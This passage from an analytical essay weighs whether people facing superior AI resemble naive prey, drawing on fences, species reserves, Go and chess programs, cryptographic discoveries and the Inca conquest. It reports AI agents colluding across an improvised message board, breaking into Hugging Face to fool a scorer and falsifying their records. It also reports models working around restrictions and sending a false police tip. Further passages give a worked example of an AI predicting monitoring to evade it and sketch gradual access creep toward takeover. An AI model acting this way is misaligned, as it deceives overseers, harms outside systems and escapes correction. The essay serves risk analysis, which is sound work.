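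seL4's developers already knew about timing attacks as a class. NICTA (2013), an Australian research organisation that worked on the kernel, had stated that the proof "doesn't cover timing channels". Users could see from the explicit list of assumptions where an unknown attack might succeed, which is more useful than a general suspicion that something is missing. But people can list only the assumptions they have noticed. In the section on virtual memory, the developers admit that they had to identify some of the necessary conditions themselves, and that the proof would not have revealed any they missed.

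To close the timing channels, the kernel must either give each program its own part of the hardware or clear the shared parts between turns, then wait so that every switch takes the same time. The common processors that researchers tested lacked some necessary instructions, so software could not do this alone. Sison's group and its partners have built the missing features into a research processor and are working on a proof that seL4 can use them to prevent these leaks.

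Sison also describes a gap at the other end of the proof, between the kernel's mathematical description and its English manual. Programmers rely on the manual, but nobody has fully proved that the two match. A kernel could therefore follow its description perfectly and still do something a programmer did not expect.

### Flaws beneath the proof

The foundations that many proofs share can also fail. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of a file-compression program that ten AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs. Another AI agent ran the program about 105 million times on unusual inputs and found no memory errors in the program's own code.

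It did find two flaws outside the proof. One was in the unverified code that opens archive files. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run. Every version of Lean up to that time had this error, so a company that ran two separately proved Lean programs could have lost both to the same flaw.

Lean's proof checker has failed too. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports a flaw that made Lean accept a tiny bogus proof of the theorem, whose real proof takes millions of lines. The flaw affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. seL4's main proofs use a different checker, Isabelle/HOL, which can also pass its proofs to a small separate program for a second check. A false proof is less likely to get past two checkers if they share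 no code.

Proofs are also becoming easier to produce. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes how AI systems helped prove that cryptographic software in commercial use was correct. If this trend continues, more software could have this protection, but more of it would then depend on the same few proof checkers. A proof that software implements a cipher correctly would not protect against weaknesses in the cipher itself.

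### Reserves and shared causes

A defender can also keep something valuable in several places in case a barrier fails. Suppose a species lives at five sites, and each has a 10% chance of losing its population over some period. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all five populations is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

If there is also a 2% chance of a single event that destroys every site, the chance of losing everything rises from 0.00001 to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00001, which is about 2%, or 2,000 times as high.

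| Number of sites | Chance of losing all, if independent | Chance with a 2% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 11.8% |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 3.0% |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.1% |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 2.0% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 2.0% |

Adding sites after the third makes almost no difference, while reducing the shared risk helps much more. With three sites and a shared risk of 0.5%, the chance of losing everything is about 0.6%, which is lower than with ten sites and a shared risk of 2%.

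Two fences completed in 2013 at Makamakaole, on the island of Maui, shared a weakness because both were made of the same galvanised steel. By 2015 both had corroded, and rats recolonised both enclosures. If the fences had been made of different materials, one might have lasted.

Many species have no reserve population. *Globally important islands where eradicating invasive mammals will benefit highly threatened vertebrates* examined 1,279 islands with highly threatened animals and found that most of the populations belonged to species that live on only one island. People had introduced mammals to 58% of the islands.

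Whether reserves fail independently depends on the attacker as well as the sites. Unlike a storm, a human attacker who destroys one reserve might look for the others, and would have good reason to search for a weakness that they share. Using different products does not guarantee independence. Carlini and colleagues report that their model could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system, so a defender who kept copies on three of them could still lose all three.

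Someone who takes over a network may be able to erase both the original data and any backup still connected to it. A disconnected backup should survive, but it will contain corrupted data if the defender made it after the attacker corrupted the original. Keeping backups from several dates helps if the oldest predates the attack. Staff also need to practise restoring backups, or they may discover too late that one does not work.

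**Manual fallbacks** keep essential work going without the system under attack. A hospital that can use paper records can keep treating patients without knowing what disabled its computers, but it needs enough staff who know the paper procedures. If it normally treats 100 patients a day and can treat only 40 on paper, it can treat the most urgent cases while the other 60 patients wait.

**Fast breeding** lets a population recover from an attack, but only if some animals survive and the next attack comes late enough. Suppose predators breach a fence and kill three quarters of the population. At a growth rate of 30% a year, the population recovers in a little over five years. At 5%, it needs about 28. If breaches happen every ten years, the faster-growing population recovers each time, while the slower one falls to about 10% of its original size after the second breach and 4% after the third.

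### Removing the attacker

Defenders can sometimes remove an attacker instead of blocking it. Woinarski and colleagues report that people have eradicated cats from 31 Australian islands and foxes from 17. The largest island cleared of cats covers 633 square kilometres. Eradicating either predator from the mainland is not currently feasible, and both remain on many other islands.

After an eradication, native animals can use the whole area, and there may be no fence to maintain. But the sea and the people who inspect boats and cargo still have to keep new predators out, because removal may not last without some barrier.

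In New Zealand, managers cleared introduced possums from 11,642 hectares of the mainland. According to *Targeted Mop up and Robust Response Tools*, this cost about NZ$160 per hectare, or NZ$1.9 million in total. Keeping the area clear costs about NZ$15 per hectare a year, so upkeep will equal the initial cost after about 11 years. Most of the area's river boundary seems wide, fast and cold enough to deter possums. Over two years, possums returned only around the upper reaches of one river and a nearby mountain pass, so managers knew where to concentrate their work.

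Removal is easiest early, because the attackers are few and have not spread. A delay that lets in a few more animals can mean that managers never finish the job. Suppose they can catch 20 animals a month, and those that remain then double in number. If they start with 38 animals, they catch 20 and leave 18, which become 36, and they clear the site in the fifth month. If they start with 42, the 22 that remain become 44, and the population keeps growing despite the same effort.

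The Hawaiian fences show a similar difference between species. Wherever mongooses got in, managers trapped them quickly, and none established a new population, but rodents recolonised four of nine sites. Young and VanderWerf note that identifying an incursion typically takes one or two months, by which time rats may already have bred.

Unlike a wall, early removal also requires somebody to notice the newcomer and see that it is a threat. On Guam, people at the northern tip became aware of the brown tree snake only after it had spread across the island.

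Managers can reduce this delay by looking for any arrival, not just the species they expect. At Kīlauea Point on Kauai, they have put seven cameras at the ends, gates and other weak points of a new fence. Software discards the empty pictures and emails staff the ones that contain an animal.

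## Whether AI systems use strategies people lack concepts for

AI systems have surprised experts in games, mathematics, cryptography, computer security and persuasion. Sometimes nobody had thought of the strategy. In most documented cases, though, people knew that kind of strategy but underestimated how well the AI could carry it out or neglected to guard against it. In the clearest case of a missing concept, the defender was itself an AI system.

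### Go and chess

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, four games to one. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, and some commentators at first took it for a mistake. AlphaGo had estimated the probability of a human playing there at about 1 in 10,000.

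The move was a shoulder hit, an old technique that presses diagonally on an opponent's stone. Professionals rarely played it so far from the edge because it seemed to give the opponent too much territory along the side. Lee knew the technique but undervalued it there, so AlphaGo outplayed him. Two games later, Lee won with a move that AlphaGo had also rated at about 1 in 10,000.

AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, published in *PNAS* in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched its network for chess concepts that human players might not have. They looked for patterns of internal activity that went with particular choices of plan, then dropped those that human games could account for and those they could not teach to another chess network by showing it example positions.

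Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions of the same kinds. All four improved. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the concepts themselves, because there were so few players and no comparison group that practised without the lessons.

Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may encode knowledge that people lack, but none that is "ultimately" beyond human grasp. They had already filtered out the concepts that were hardest to teach, which weakens that conclusion. The grandmasters also had a set of matched examples to learn from, while someone under attack might see only one example.

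### The superhuman Go program that weak players can beat

KataGo is a freely available Go program that plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how researchers trained another program solely to beat it. The attacker was so weak at ordinary Go that human amateurs could defeat it. It won by luring KataGo into building a ring of connected stones around a small group, and then surrounding the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it.

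The attacker could still win when KataGo calculated more, examining up to 10 million positions per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack and used it without a computer's help to beat several superhuman programs convincingly.

KataGo's developer then trained the program on examples of the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a newly trained attacker still won 65% of its games against the version from December 2023. The developer added more examples, but another new attacker won 56% of its games against the version from May 2024, even though that version examined about 65,000 positions per move. Attackers had won more often against the original program, so the training had helped. The researchers also tried repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of network, but newly trained attackers could still beat both.

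The new attacks used rings of different shapes, all of which human players can handle easily. KataGo had learned to defend against many examples without learning the general idea behind them. A human who understands why one ring is in danger can apply the same reasoning to other rings.

KataGo lacks a concept of the attack only in a loose sense, since it can consider every legal move and could in principle find the right defence by searching long enough. It is still the best-documented case of a defender failing because how it judges positions doesn't properly account for the attack. The newest version tested dates from May 2024, so the tests don't show whether current versions have the same weakness.

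### A proof and two published attacks

In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-standing problem about the limits of quantum computers. The theorem implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about a large body of data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reports that the company's research system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run.

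People had wanted to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture for years but had not found a way. The proof took a new route, but experts could follow it. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*, reports that people had read and understood the proof and that the proof checker Lean had certified it.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that its researchers found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One greatly weakens HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures. The other improves on earlier attacks on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use.

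eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* reports that the AES attack sped up an approach cryptographers already knew, and that the model worked on HAWK for about 60 hours. Both attacks are of a familiar kind, and AI improved on what people had done.

Experts can sometimes confirm that an attack works before they understand it. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can check the HAWK attack by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme and seeing whether it recovers the keys. The AES attack is harder to check because the calculation, though somewhat easier than before, is still impractical. A proof in Lean can help, but a human expert may still have to confirm that the theorem states the intended claim.

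### Cryptographic weaknesses that remain secret

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they had always been there. The companies told the US government before the announcement and saw no immediate threat to the public.

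Cryptographers have always allowed for someone finding a mathematical shortcut through a cipher, so they had anticipated this kind of attack, though not the specific shortcut. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Whitehouse learned of it through classified channels and declined to name the algorithms. It is less certain that the discovery was new to everyone, because, as Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, only people with access to classified information can say whether the US National Security Agency (NSA) already knew of it.

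Most defenders received instructions without an explanation. The NSA told operators of sensitive government systems to list the encryption methods they use, identify equipment they cannot update, and move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI say the post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Both companies had planned to switch in several years but moved the date up to the first half of 2027.

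An operator can follow this advice without understanding the attack, just as the warehouse owner could choose the vault without being able to describe the third kind of thief. But the owner had to judge for herself that the vault would help, while the operator has to trust someone who has seen the attack. The advice also comes too late for some secrets, because new encryption cannot protect messages that adversaries have already copied. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later.

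Secrecy made it harder to judge how urgent the problem was. Three US government cybersecurity bodies, ONCD, NSA, and CISA, saw no "immediate and widespread threat", while the head of the internet company Cloudflare urged people not to underestimate it. Soghoian warns that a rushed change could itself take important systems offline.

The instructions also gave outsiders clues about the attack's target. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA told operators to remove several encryption methods, including some that many websites use. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the choice of methods that the attack might work on ordinary computers against a common type of elliptic-curve cryptography. Defenders who want to keep an attack secret therefore face a trade-off, because more specific advice protects people better but reveals more about the attack.

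A few days earlier, Anthropic had published a separate theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the replacement standards. The attack does not threaten their use in practice, but Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the company was somewhat less confident in them over the long run. Otto concludes that organisations need to be able to replace any algorithm quickly. That seems right, since being able to do so would also help if the next weakness turned up in the replacement.

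Governments partly determine how soon the wider public will understand the weaknesses. Soghoian cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed that the agency see the findings of any future work first.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two of its models, agents running on them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

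Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. They soon found another way to produce the right answers, but their reasoning showed that they expected an automated scorer to check how they had got those answers. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The scorer did not make this check. A defender who had asked what was worth stealing would probably have guarded the answers, and would not have guessed that the attackers wanted information about the scorer.

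*The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, by the security company Recorded Future, describes the agents' methods as largely familiar from attacks by people. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* agrees, but argues that an agent can try 500 approaches where a human hacker might test five. Security teams may therefore face attacks they had thought of but dismissed as impractical.

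The agents did use software flaws that nobody had reported before. But security teams routinely assume that their software contains undiscovered flaws, so the attacks were new examples of a known kind.

OpenAI also had warnings before the break-in. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training begin leaving notes for one another, and an internal team notices some of this |
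| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm, and the staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | Testing resumes |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board by a different method |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity and connects it to the break-in |

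The staff who investigated the June alarm saw the message board, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not recognize its significance. This was neglect more than a missing concept, because they had a description of what the agents were doing but did not see where it might lead.

*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists five mistaken assumptions that Cotra, who studies AI risk professionally, held before the investigation. Cotra had expected a few agents working more or less separately to steal answers, but found large teams, several message boards and an interest in the scorer. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Agents also worked on ways to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained some false entries.

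Researchers had predicted behaviour like this in general terms. In a LessWrong comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one editor wrote that such deceptive and ruthless behaviour was expected, but accurate predictions of the details were not. A general prediction can give a company reason to build better barriers and watch its agents more closely, but it is less useful to someone on call deciding whether a particular alarm matters.

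### Mistakes that let models reach real systems

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes milder incidents in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, a model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, a model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, whose system marked it as spam. Fortune covers this incident, which took about two months to come to light, in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

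Some earlier incidents had an even simpler cause. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes tests in which Claude was told it had no internet access, although someone had connected it by mistake. Models then attacked real systems, apparently treating them as part of a simulation. The same outside partner built the tests in all four cases.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that, in tests using the company's own isolation tools, it found no model that had broken through the barrier. Models had exploited mistakes people made when setting up the barriers, but this did not compromise any outside systems. The models did not need a new method because a way through already existed, as it did for the rats that used an old drainage channel to get past a Hawaiian fence.

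### Persuasion

An AI system could also influence people in ways they do not recognise as influence. The best evidence so far is about ordinary conversation. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Debaters and canvassers also persuade people by talking to them, so the AI systems seem to be better at a known skill. However, the result alone does not rule out a new technique, because it does not show how the systems persuaded people.

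*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, without telling them that it was trying to persuade them. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

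If people were vulnerable mainly because they did not recognise persuasion, the hidden version should have done better than the open one. But the comparison is not quite equal, because users may have heard far fewer arguments in the hidden version. It had to wait for the policy to come up, whereas an open conversation concentrates on it. The experiment is good evidence that this form of covert influence is weak, but it is little evidence about strategies an AI might devise for itself, because it tested one strategy that people had designed.

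### How soon people understand a new strategy

None of these cases clearly shows an AI defeating people with a strategy they could not have conceived of. AlphaZero's chess concepts come closest, but grandmasters could learn at least some of them. More often, AIs search further, work faster or act in larger numbers than people had planned for. That can be just as damaging, but defenders can prepare for it by assuming that known attacks will get cheaper and better.

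People have generally understood the strategies soon after seeing them. Commentators could discuss move 37 during the game, and experts worked through the Aaronson-Ambainis proof within weeks. In both cases they could see every move or the whole proof, and nobody was hiding anything. The Hugging Face investigation took longer. Wijk and colleagues published their findings about six weeks after the break-in, using over a thousand full transcripts and AI models to help read them. They relied on one of the models involved in the incident for much of that reading, and readers on LessWrong noted a case in which an AI analyst had failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious.

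Understanding an attack does not always lead to a fix. People could explain KataGo's weakness, and even exploit it by hand, but the program kept losing to new versions of the attack.

The documented cases are also a biased sample, because of a filter similar to the extinction filter. People have to notice a strategy before they can study it, so this evidence would miss the strategies that people understand least. For example, the agents' attempts to falsify their records that investigators found were small and fairly obvious, but Cotra could not rule out more extensive ones that they had missed.

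## Whether people facing superior AI are like naive prey

The documented cases are a poor guide to what a much better planner might do, and the comparison with naive prey offers another way to think about it. As an argument, it has four premises:

1. A superior planner will find strategies that its opponents have no concept of.
2. The opponents will not recognise these strategies in time.
3. The first serious failure may leave them no chance to learn.
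4. Their defences must therefore not depend on recognition.

The fourth claim follows from the other three. On the usual account, Guam's forest birds fit the whole argument. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on the risks of superintelligent AI, cites the brown tree snake as a precedent, along with the Spanish conquest of Peru. But the essay attributes the success of such invaders to a local advantage and fast breeding, both of which could harm even prey that recognised the invader.

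### Ants and the anteater farm

Nobody can give a direct example of a strategy that people could not conceive of, because whoever gave it would have conceived of it. Conitzer's chapter *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* avoids this problem by imagining that ants had somehow made humans serve the ants' interests, and it tells the story through invented memoirs by those humans.

In the first memoir, humans build bridges for the ants and spear any anteater that comes near, but they never study disease, so they cannot help when an infection destroys the colonies. In the second, humans have more freedom to act, and they get great satisfaction from killing anteaters. They breed anteaters on enormous farms, release them beside the colonies and spear them, sometimes too late to save the ants. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards because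 they cannot grasp what an anteater farm is. Conitzer suggests that people dealing with a superintelligent AI might likewise never be able to understand what had happened to them.

One objection to this comparison is that people, unlike ants, have general concepts such as "theft" and "deception", which describe what someone does to a victim without specifying the method. A shopkeeper who counts the stock every week will notice missing goods even if the thief used a method nobody has heard of. Most of the surprising things AI systems have done so far also fit categories people already had.

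However, a defender can have the right concept and still apply it to the wrong thing. Suppose the ants have some notion of an anteater attack. They would notice more attacks than before, and each time see humans rushing to their aid. They would therefore blame the anteaters and trust the humans more. The shopkeeper has a similar problem if the thief takes something the weekly count leaves out, such as customers' card details.

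Conitzer's story also assumes that AI is as far above people as people are above ants. The chapter discusses a smaller gap, in which AI understands every subject about as well as a very talented person could understand one subject after a lifetime of study. People could then follow the AI's plans with enough effort and help. Conitzer doubts the gap will stay that small, because humans appeared only recently and are unlikely to be near the limit of intelligence. Conitzer adds that people still have little intuition for quantum physics after a century. That example is less worrying for a defender, since physicists can predict quantum effects very accurately without finding them intuitive, and a defender mostly needs to predict and block attacks.

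The argument requires only that people have not thought of an attack when it comes, even if they could have understood it. History has many examples of this. Conitzer also describes AI that is vastly better than people in some respects, such as speed or engineering, but still worse in others, and finds this more realistic than a small gap in everything. Such a system could often surprise people. The first premise is therefore plausible if it means that a superior planner will find methods its opponents have not thought of, most of them probably of a familiar kind.

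### Whether people would notice in time

Prey cannot prepare for a predator that neither they nor their ancestors have met, but people can reason about threats they have only heard of. Scandinavian hunters, for example, shot fewer moose in the first season after wolves moved in. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, written with extensive help from an AI system, is an attempt to prepare for superintelligent AI. It lists thirteen ways that such AI could go wrong and looks for past disasters that resemble each one.

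People can also inspect an AI system in ways that a bandicoot cannot inspect a fox. They can read records of what it did, put copies of it through the same situation hundreds of times, and examine the activity inside its network. These large advantages make the second premise much less certain for people than for prey.

An AI system may be able to read published research on how developers monitor AI, work out which behaviors they look for, and avoid them. A fox, by contrast, doesn't study how bettongs detect foxes. It arrives with hunting methods that evolved elsewhere, and they either work or fail.

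Suppose an AI could choose among 100 plans, and its developers' monitoring would catch 95 of them. If it chose at random, it would get through 5% of the time. Suppose instead that it can partly predict the monitoring, so that it keeps all 5 plans that would work and rejects nine tenths of the others. It would then be choosing among 5 good plans and an average of 9.5 bad ones, and would get through about 34% of the time. With perfect predictions it would always get through. The monitoring catches 95% of possible plans in each case, so a developer who knew only that figure would badly underestimate the danger.

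Developers can make their checks harder to predict by keeping some of them secret. They can also use other AI systems to look for attacks. An AI that plans better than any person may not plan better than people working with several AI systems almost as capable as it is. Conitzer sees some hope in such help, but warns that a less advanced AI would probably understand as little as people do about how things look to a superintelligent one.

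A helper may not need to see things that way. Noticing that a payment has no invoice, or that a program is requesting access it has never needed, could be enough. Making sure the helper is on the defenders' side is harder. In the Hugging Face break-in, hundreds of agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart worked together.

The second premise is therefore too strong. People may fail to recognise a new strategy in time. This risk is greater when the attacker is more capable relative to the whole defence, including any AI systems that help, and when the attacker knows more about that defence.

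### Whether there would be a second chance

People can try to survive early failures and learn from them by releasing AI systems gradually. A developer can give a new model to a few users, watch what goes wrong and withdraw it if necessary. The failures of weak systems then work like the small toads that make a predator sick without killing it. Companies have changed how they test their models after incidents that did limited damage, which is some evidence for this comparison.

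Toads, though, do not choose when a predator bites them, whereas an AI system that can plan might wait to attack until it expects to succeed. Suppose developers build ten successive versions that are all too weak to carry out a serious attack. If each version has a 30% chance of trying anyway and failing visibly, the chance of at least one warning is about 97%. If each has a 2% chance, the chance of a warning is about 18%. These figures assume the versions act independently. Versions with similar training might all try or all wait, which would make it more likely that developers get no warning.

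Gradual release does not help much against harm that is sudden enough to destroy people's ability to respond, or against harm that stays hidden. For example, an AI system that maintains a company's computers might give itself slightly more access every month, always for a reasonable purpose. No single step would count as a failure. By the time anyone objected, the system might control the tools they would need to reverse the changes.

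The third premise is only that the first serious failure *may* leave no chance to learn, which is hard to deny. Most failures will probably leave a chance, as the known ones have. This is somewhat reassuring about systems like today's, but less so about a system that can judge when an attempt would fail.

### Atahualpa at Cajamarca

On 16 November 1532, the Spanish conquistador Francisco Pizarro, with 168 men, captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in Cajamarca, although Atahualpa had a large army nearby. According to *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, the conquest that followed shows that a small but cognitively superior attacker needs to seize only a few critical levers of power.

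In *The Conquest of the Incas*, an extract from *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, Diamond attributes Atahualpa's mistake to a lack of information. The Spaniards had begun conquering Panama in 1510, about 600 miles from the Inca border, but news of them apparently did not reach the Incas until Pizarro landed in Peru in 1527. An envoy who spent two days with Pizarro's party in 1532 told Atahualpa that the Spaniards were not fighting men and that 200 Indians could tie them all up. Diamond writes that it "never occurred to Atahuallpa" that the Spaniards were formidable and would attack without provocation. The Spaniards, by contrast, knew about many distant peoples from books, and Pizarro modelled the ambush on what Hernán Cortés had done in Mexico.

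Atahualpa understood war and the capture of rulers, though he may sound like naive prey. His own captains had just defeated and captured his brother Huascar, the acknowledged Inca ruler in Cusco. He had evidently considered the danger from the Spaniards too, since there was otherwise no reason to discuss how many men it would take to tie them up, but the envoy's report misinformed him about it.

Covey (2019), in *Reading between the Lines at Cajamarca*, argues that Atahualpa's capture was a betrayal of diplomacy rather than a battle. The day before, Spanish horsemen visited his camp with gifts and an offer to fight for him. He gave them maize beer, an Inca sign that they were now his subjects. The next day he came to the city on a litter, with an unarmed bodyguard that sang and cleared the road. He found the square empty and sent people into the surrounding buildings, where they discovered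 the Spaniards hiding. Atahualpa ordered the Spaniards to come out and demanded compensation for the lives and goods they had taken on their way through his lands.

So he knew the Spaniards were violent, and his men found them before the Spaniards attacked. But he mistakenly treated them as unruly subjects. Among prey, this would be closest to level 2 naiveté, the wrong response to a recognised threat.

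Pizarro is also a poor example of a superior planner. Covey describes the Spaniards as so afraid of an Inca attack the night before the capture that one witness remembered men wetting themselves. Lamana (2005), in *Beyond Exotization and Likeness*, sees the capture as the last of a long series of improvised moves in an encounter marked by "radical uncertainty". Taking a ruler hostage was also familiar to the Spaniards, whose forces had captured the king of France in 1525.

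Historians also disagree about why the empire fell. The emperor Huayna Capac died in 1527 of a disease that may have been smallpox. His eldest son died soon afterwards, and war followed between Atahualpa and Huascar. *Telltale DNA*, from the infectious-disease news service CIDRAP, reports the first direct molecular evidence that European smallpox reached the Inca realm in the early colonial period. Researchers found the virus in 2 of 13 people from a burial site in northern Chile. But material from the site dates from between 1320 and 1680, so the discovery doesn't show that smallpox arrived before Pizarro. To the extent that disease did bring down the empire, its fall isn't evidence about superior planning.

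Recent historians put more weight on local allies. Publishers Weekly's review of Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* notes that Indigenous allies vastly outnumbered the conquistadors, so that the conquest was in many respects a civil war. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) reviews Restall's book and seven others. These historians examine how various groups formed alliances for their own purposes, and reject popular explanations based on technology and disease. If they are right, the closest parallel with AI is a system that gains power because some people find it useful against their rivals, which people could understand with the concepts they already have.

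The Incas got a second chance in 1536, when Manqo Inka, a ruler who had been allied with the Spaniards, turned against them and besieged Cusco. *Re-Visualizing History* (Mikecz, 2026) describes how Manqo's armies dealt with horses, the Spaniards' one clear military advantage. They forced the riders to dismount by barricading and flooding the streets, digging holes in them and destroying bridges. Other Inca forces defeated five Spanish expeditions in a row and wiped out four of them.

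That the Incas had learned seems a likelier explanation for these victories than the steep terrain, which some historians have credited. Mikecz points out that the Incas caught some of the Spaniards on the same roads that Pizarro had used without much trouble in 1533. The Incas had time to learn after their first failure, and they nearly drove the Spaniards out of the Andes. But they were fighting on much worse terms by then, because the about 200 Spaniards in Cusco had thousands of Andean allies with them.

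The Inca case therefore gives the first premise little support. It is better evidence for the second, because it shows that defenders with the right concepts can still misjudge an attacker until it is too late to avoid disaster.

### An attacker that people build

AI developers choose what to train a system on, what it can reach and whether to run it at all, whereas nobody designed the fox's appetite or its way of hunting. Conitzer accepts that the ant story does not fit here, since humans and ants both evolved, while people create AI. People therefore resemble the settlers who released foxes in Australia as well as the animals that met them, and can prevent some encounters.

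This objection limits the comparison but does not defeat it. Developers choose how an AI is trained, but they do not choose every strategy it learns. The anteater farm illustrates this problem, since the ants got roughly what they might have asked for, which was humans eager to kill anteaters. Many people will also face AI systems that someone else built. A hospital whose computers are attacked by another company's system had no more say in that system's training than the bettongs had in the release of foxes.

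A superior AI need not be hostile, either, because it has no built-in need to harm people the way foxes need to eat other animals. If it has no aims that people would try to prevent, it has no reason to hide its plans, and people could often ask about them. The four premises are therefore not enough without the further assumption that the AI has some aim that conflicts with what people want and will work around them to achieve it.

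An AI's aims can conflict with people's without any hatred. The humans in Conitzer's second memoir are sad when an anteater eats the ants, but they keep the farms going. Still, assuming that a system has such an aim makes a large difference to the risk. If the chance that it does is 10%, the risk is a tenth of what it would be if the aim were certain. But there may be many systems, and with ten independent ones, each with a 10% chance, the chance that at least one has such an aim is 65%.

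### Whether unequal parties usually coexist

A more optimistic argument is that greater ability makes cooperation, avoidance and destruction all easier, so there is no reason to expect a more capable party to be more destructive. Stronger species often leave weaker ones alone. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves walk among their young, and the wolves, which could easily kill the young, hunt rodents instead. People protect bees because they need pollination, mostly avoid jellyfish, and ignore plankton.

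That last step does not follow, because the stronger party's choice can change even when the costs of both options fall by the same proportion. Suppose it can avoid a weaker party at a cost of 10, or drive it out at a cost of 50 and take land worth 20. Driving it out costs a net 30, so the stronger party keeps away. If its abilities improve until both options cost a tenth as much, avoidance costs 1, but driving the weaker party out costs 5 and still brings in land worth 20, for a net gain of 15.

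How common coexistence appears also depends on which pairs one counts. Most species rarely compete with people for anything, so a count of all species will make coexistence look normal. It is also easy to leave out species that people have already exterminated, which is another example of the extinction filter. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* has the opposite bias because it looks for cases that ended in serious harm. Neither kind of list can provide a probability for AI.

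The optimistic argument shows that unequal power does not automatically lead to disaster. An AI might find people useful, or find it easier to get its energy and materials from places without people. But people who survived on those terms could still have lost control over their future, even if the AI looked after them.

### What the argument still supports

A weaker form of the argument still holds. A superior AI whose aims conflict with people's may use a method that people have not thought of and may not recognise in time. Some of the resulting losses would be permanent.

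Those possibilities can justify precautions even if each is fairly unlikely. Suppose a developer puts the chance that a system has such an aim and finds such a method at 10%, the chance that staff then miss it at 40%, and the chance that the resulting loss is permanent at 25%. The chance of all three is 1%. If a permanent loss counts as 100,000 units of harm, the expected loss is 1,000 units. A barrier that stops half of these attacks, whether or not anybody recognises them, would reduce the expected loss by 500 units.

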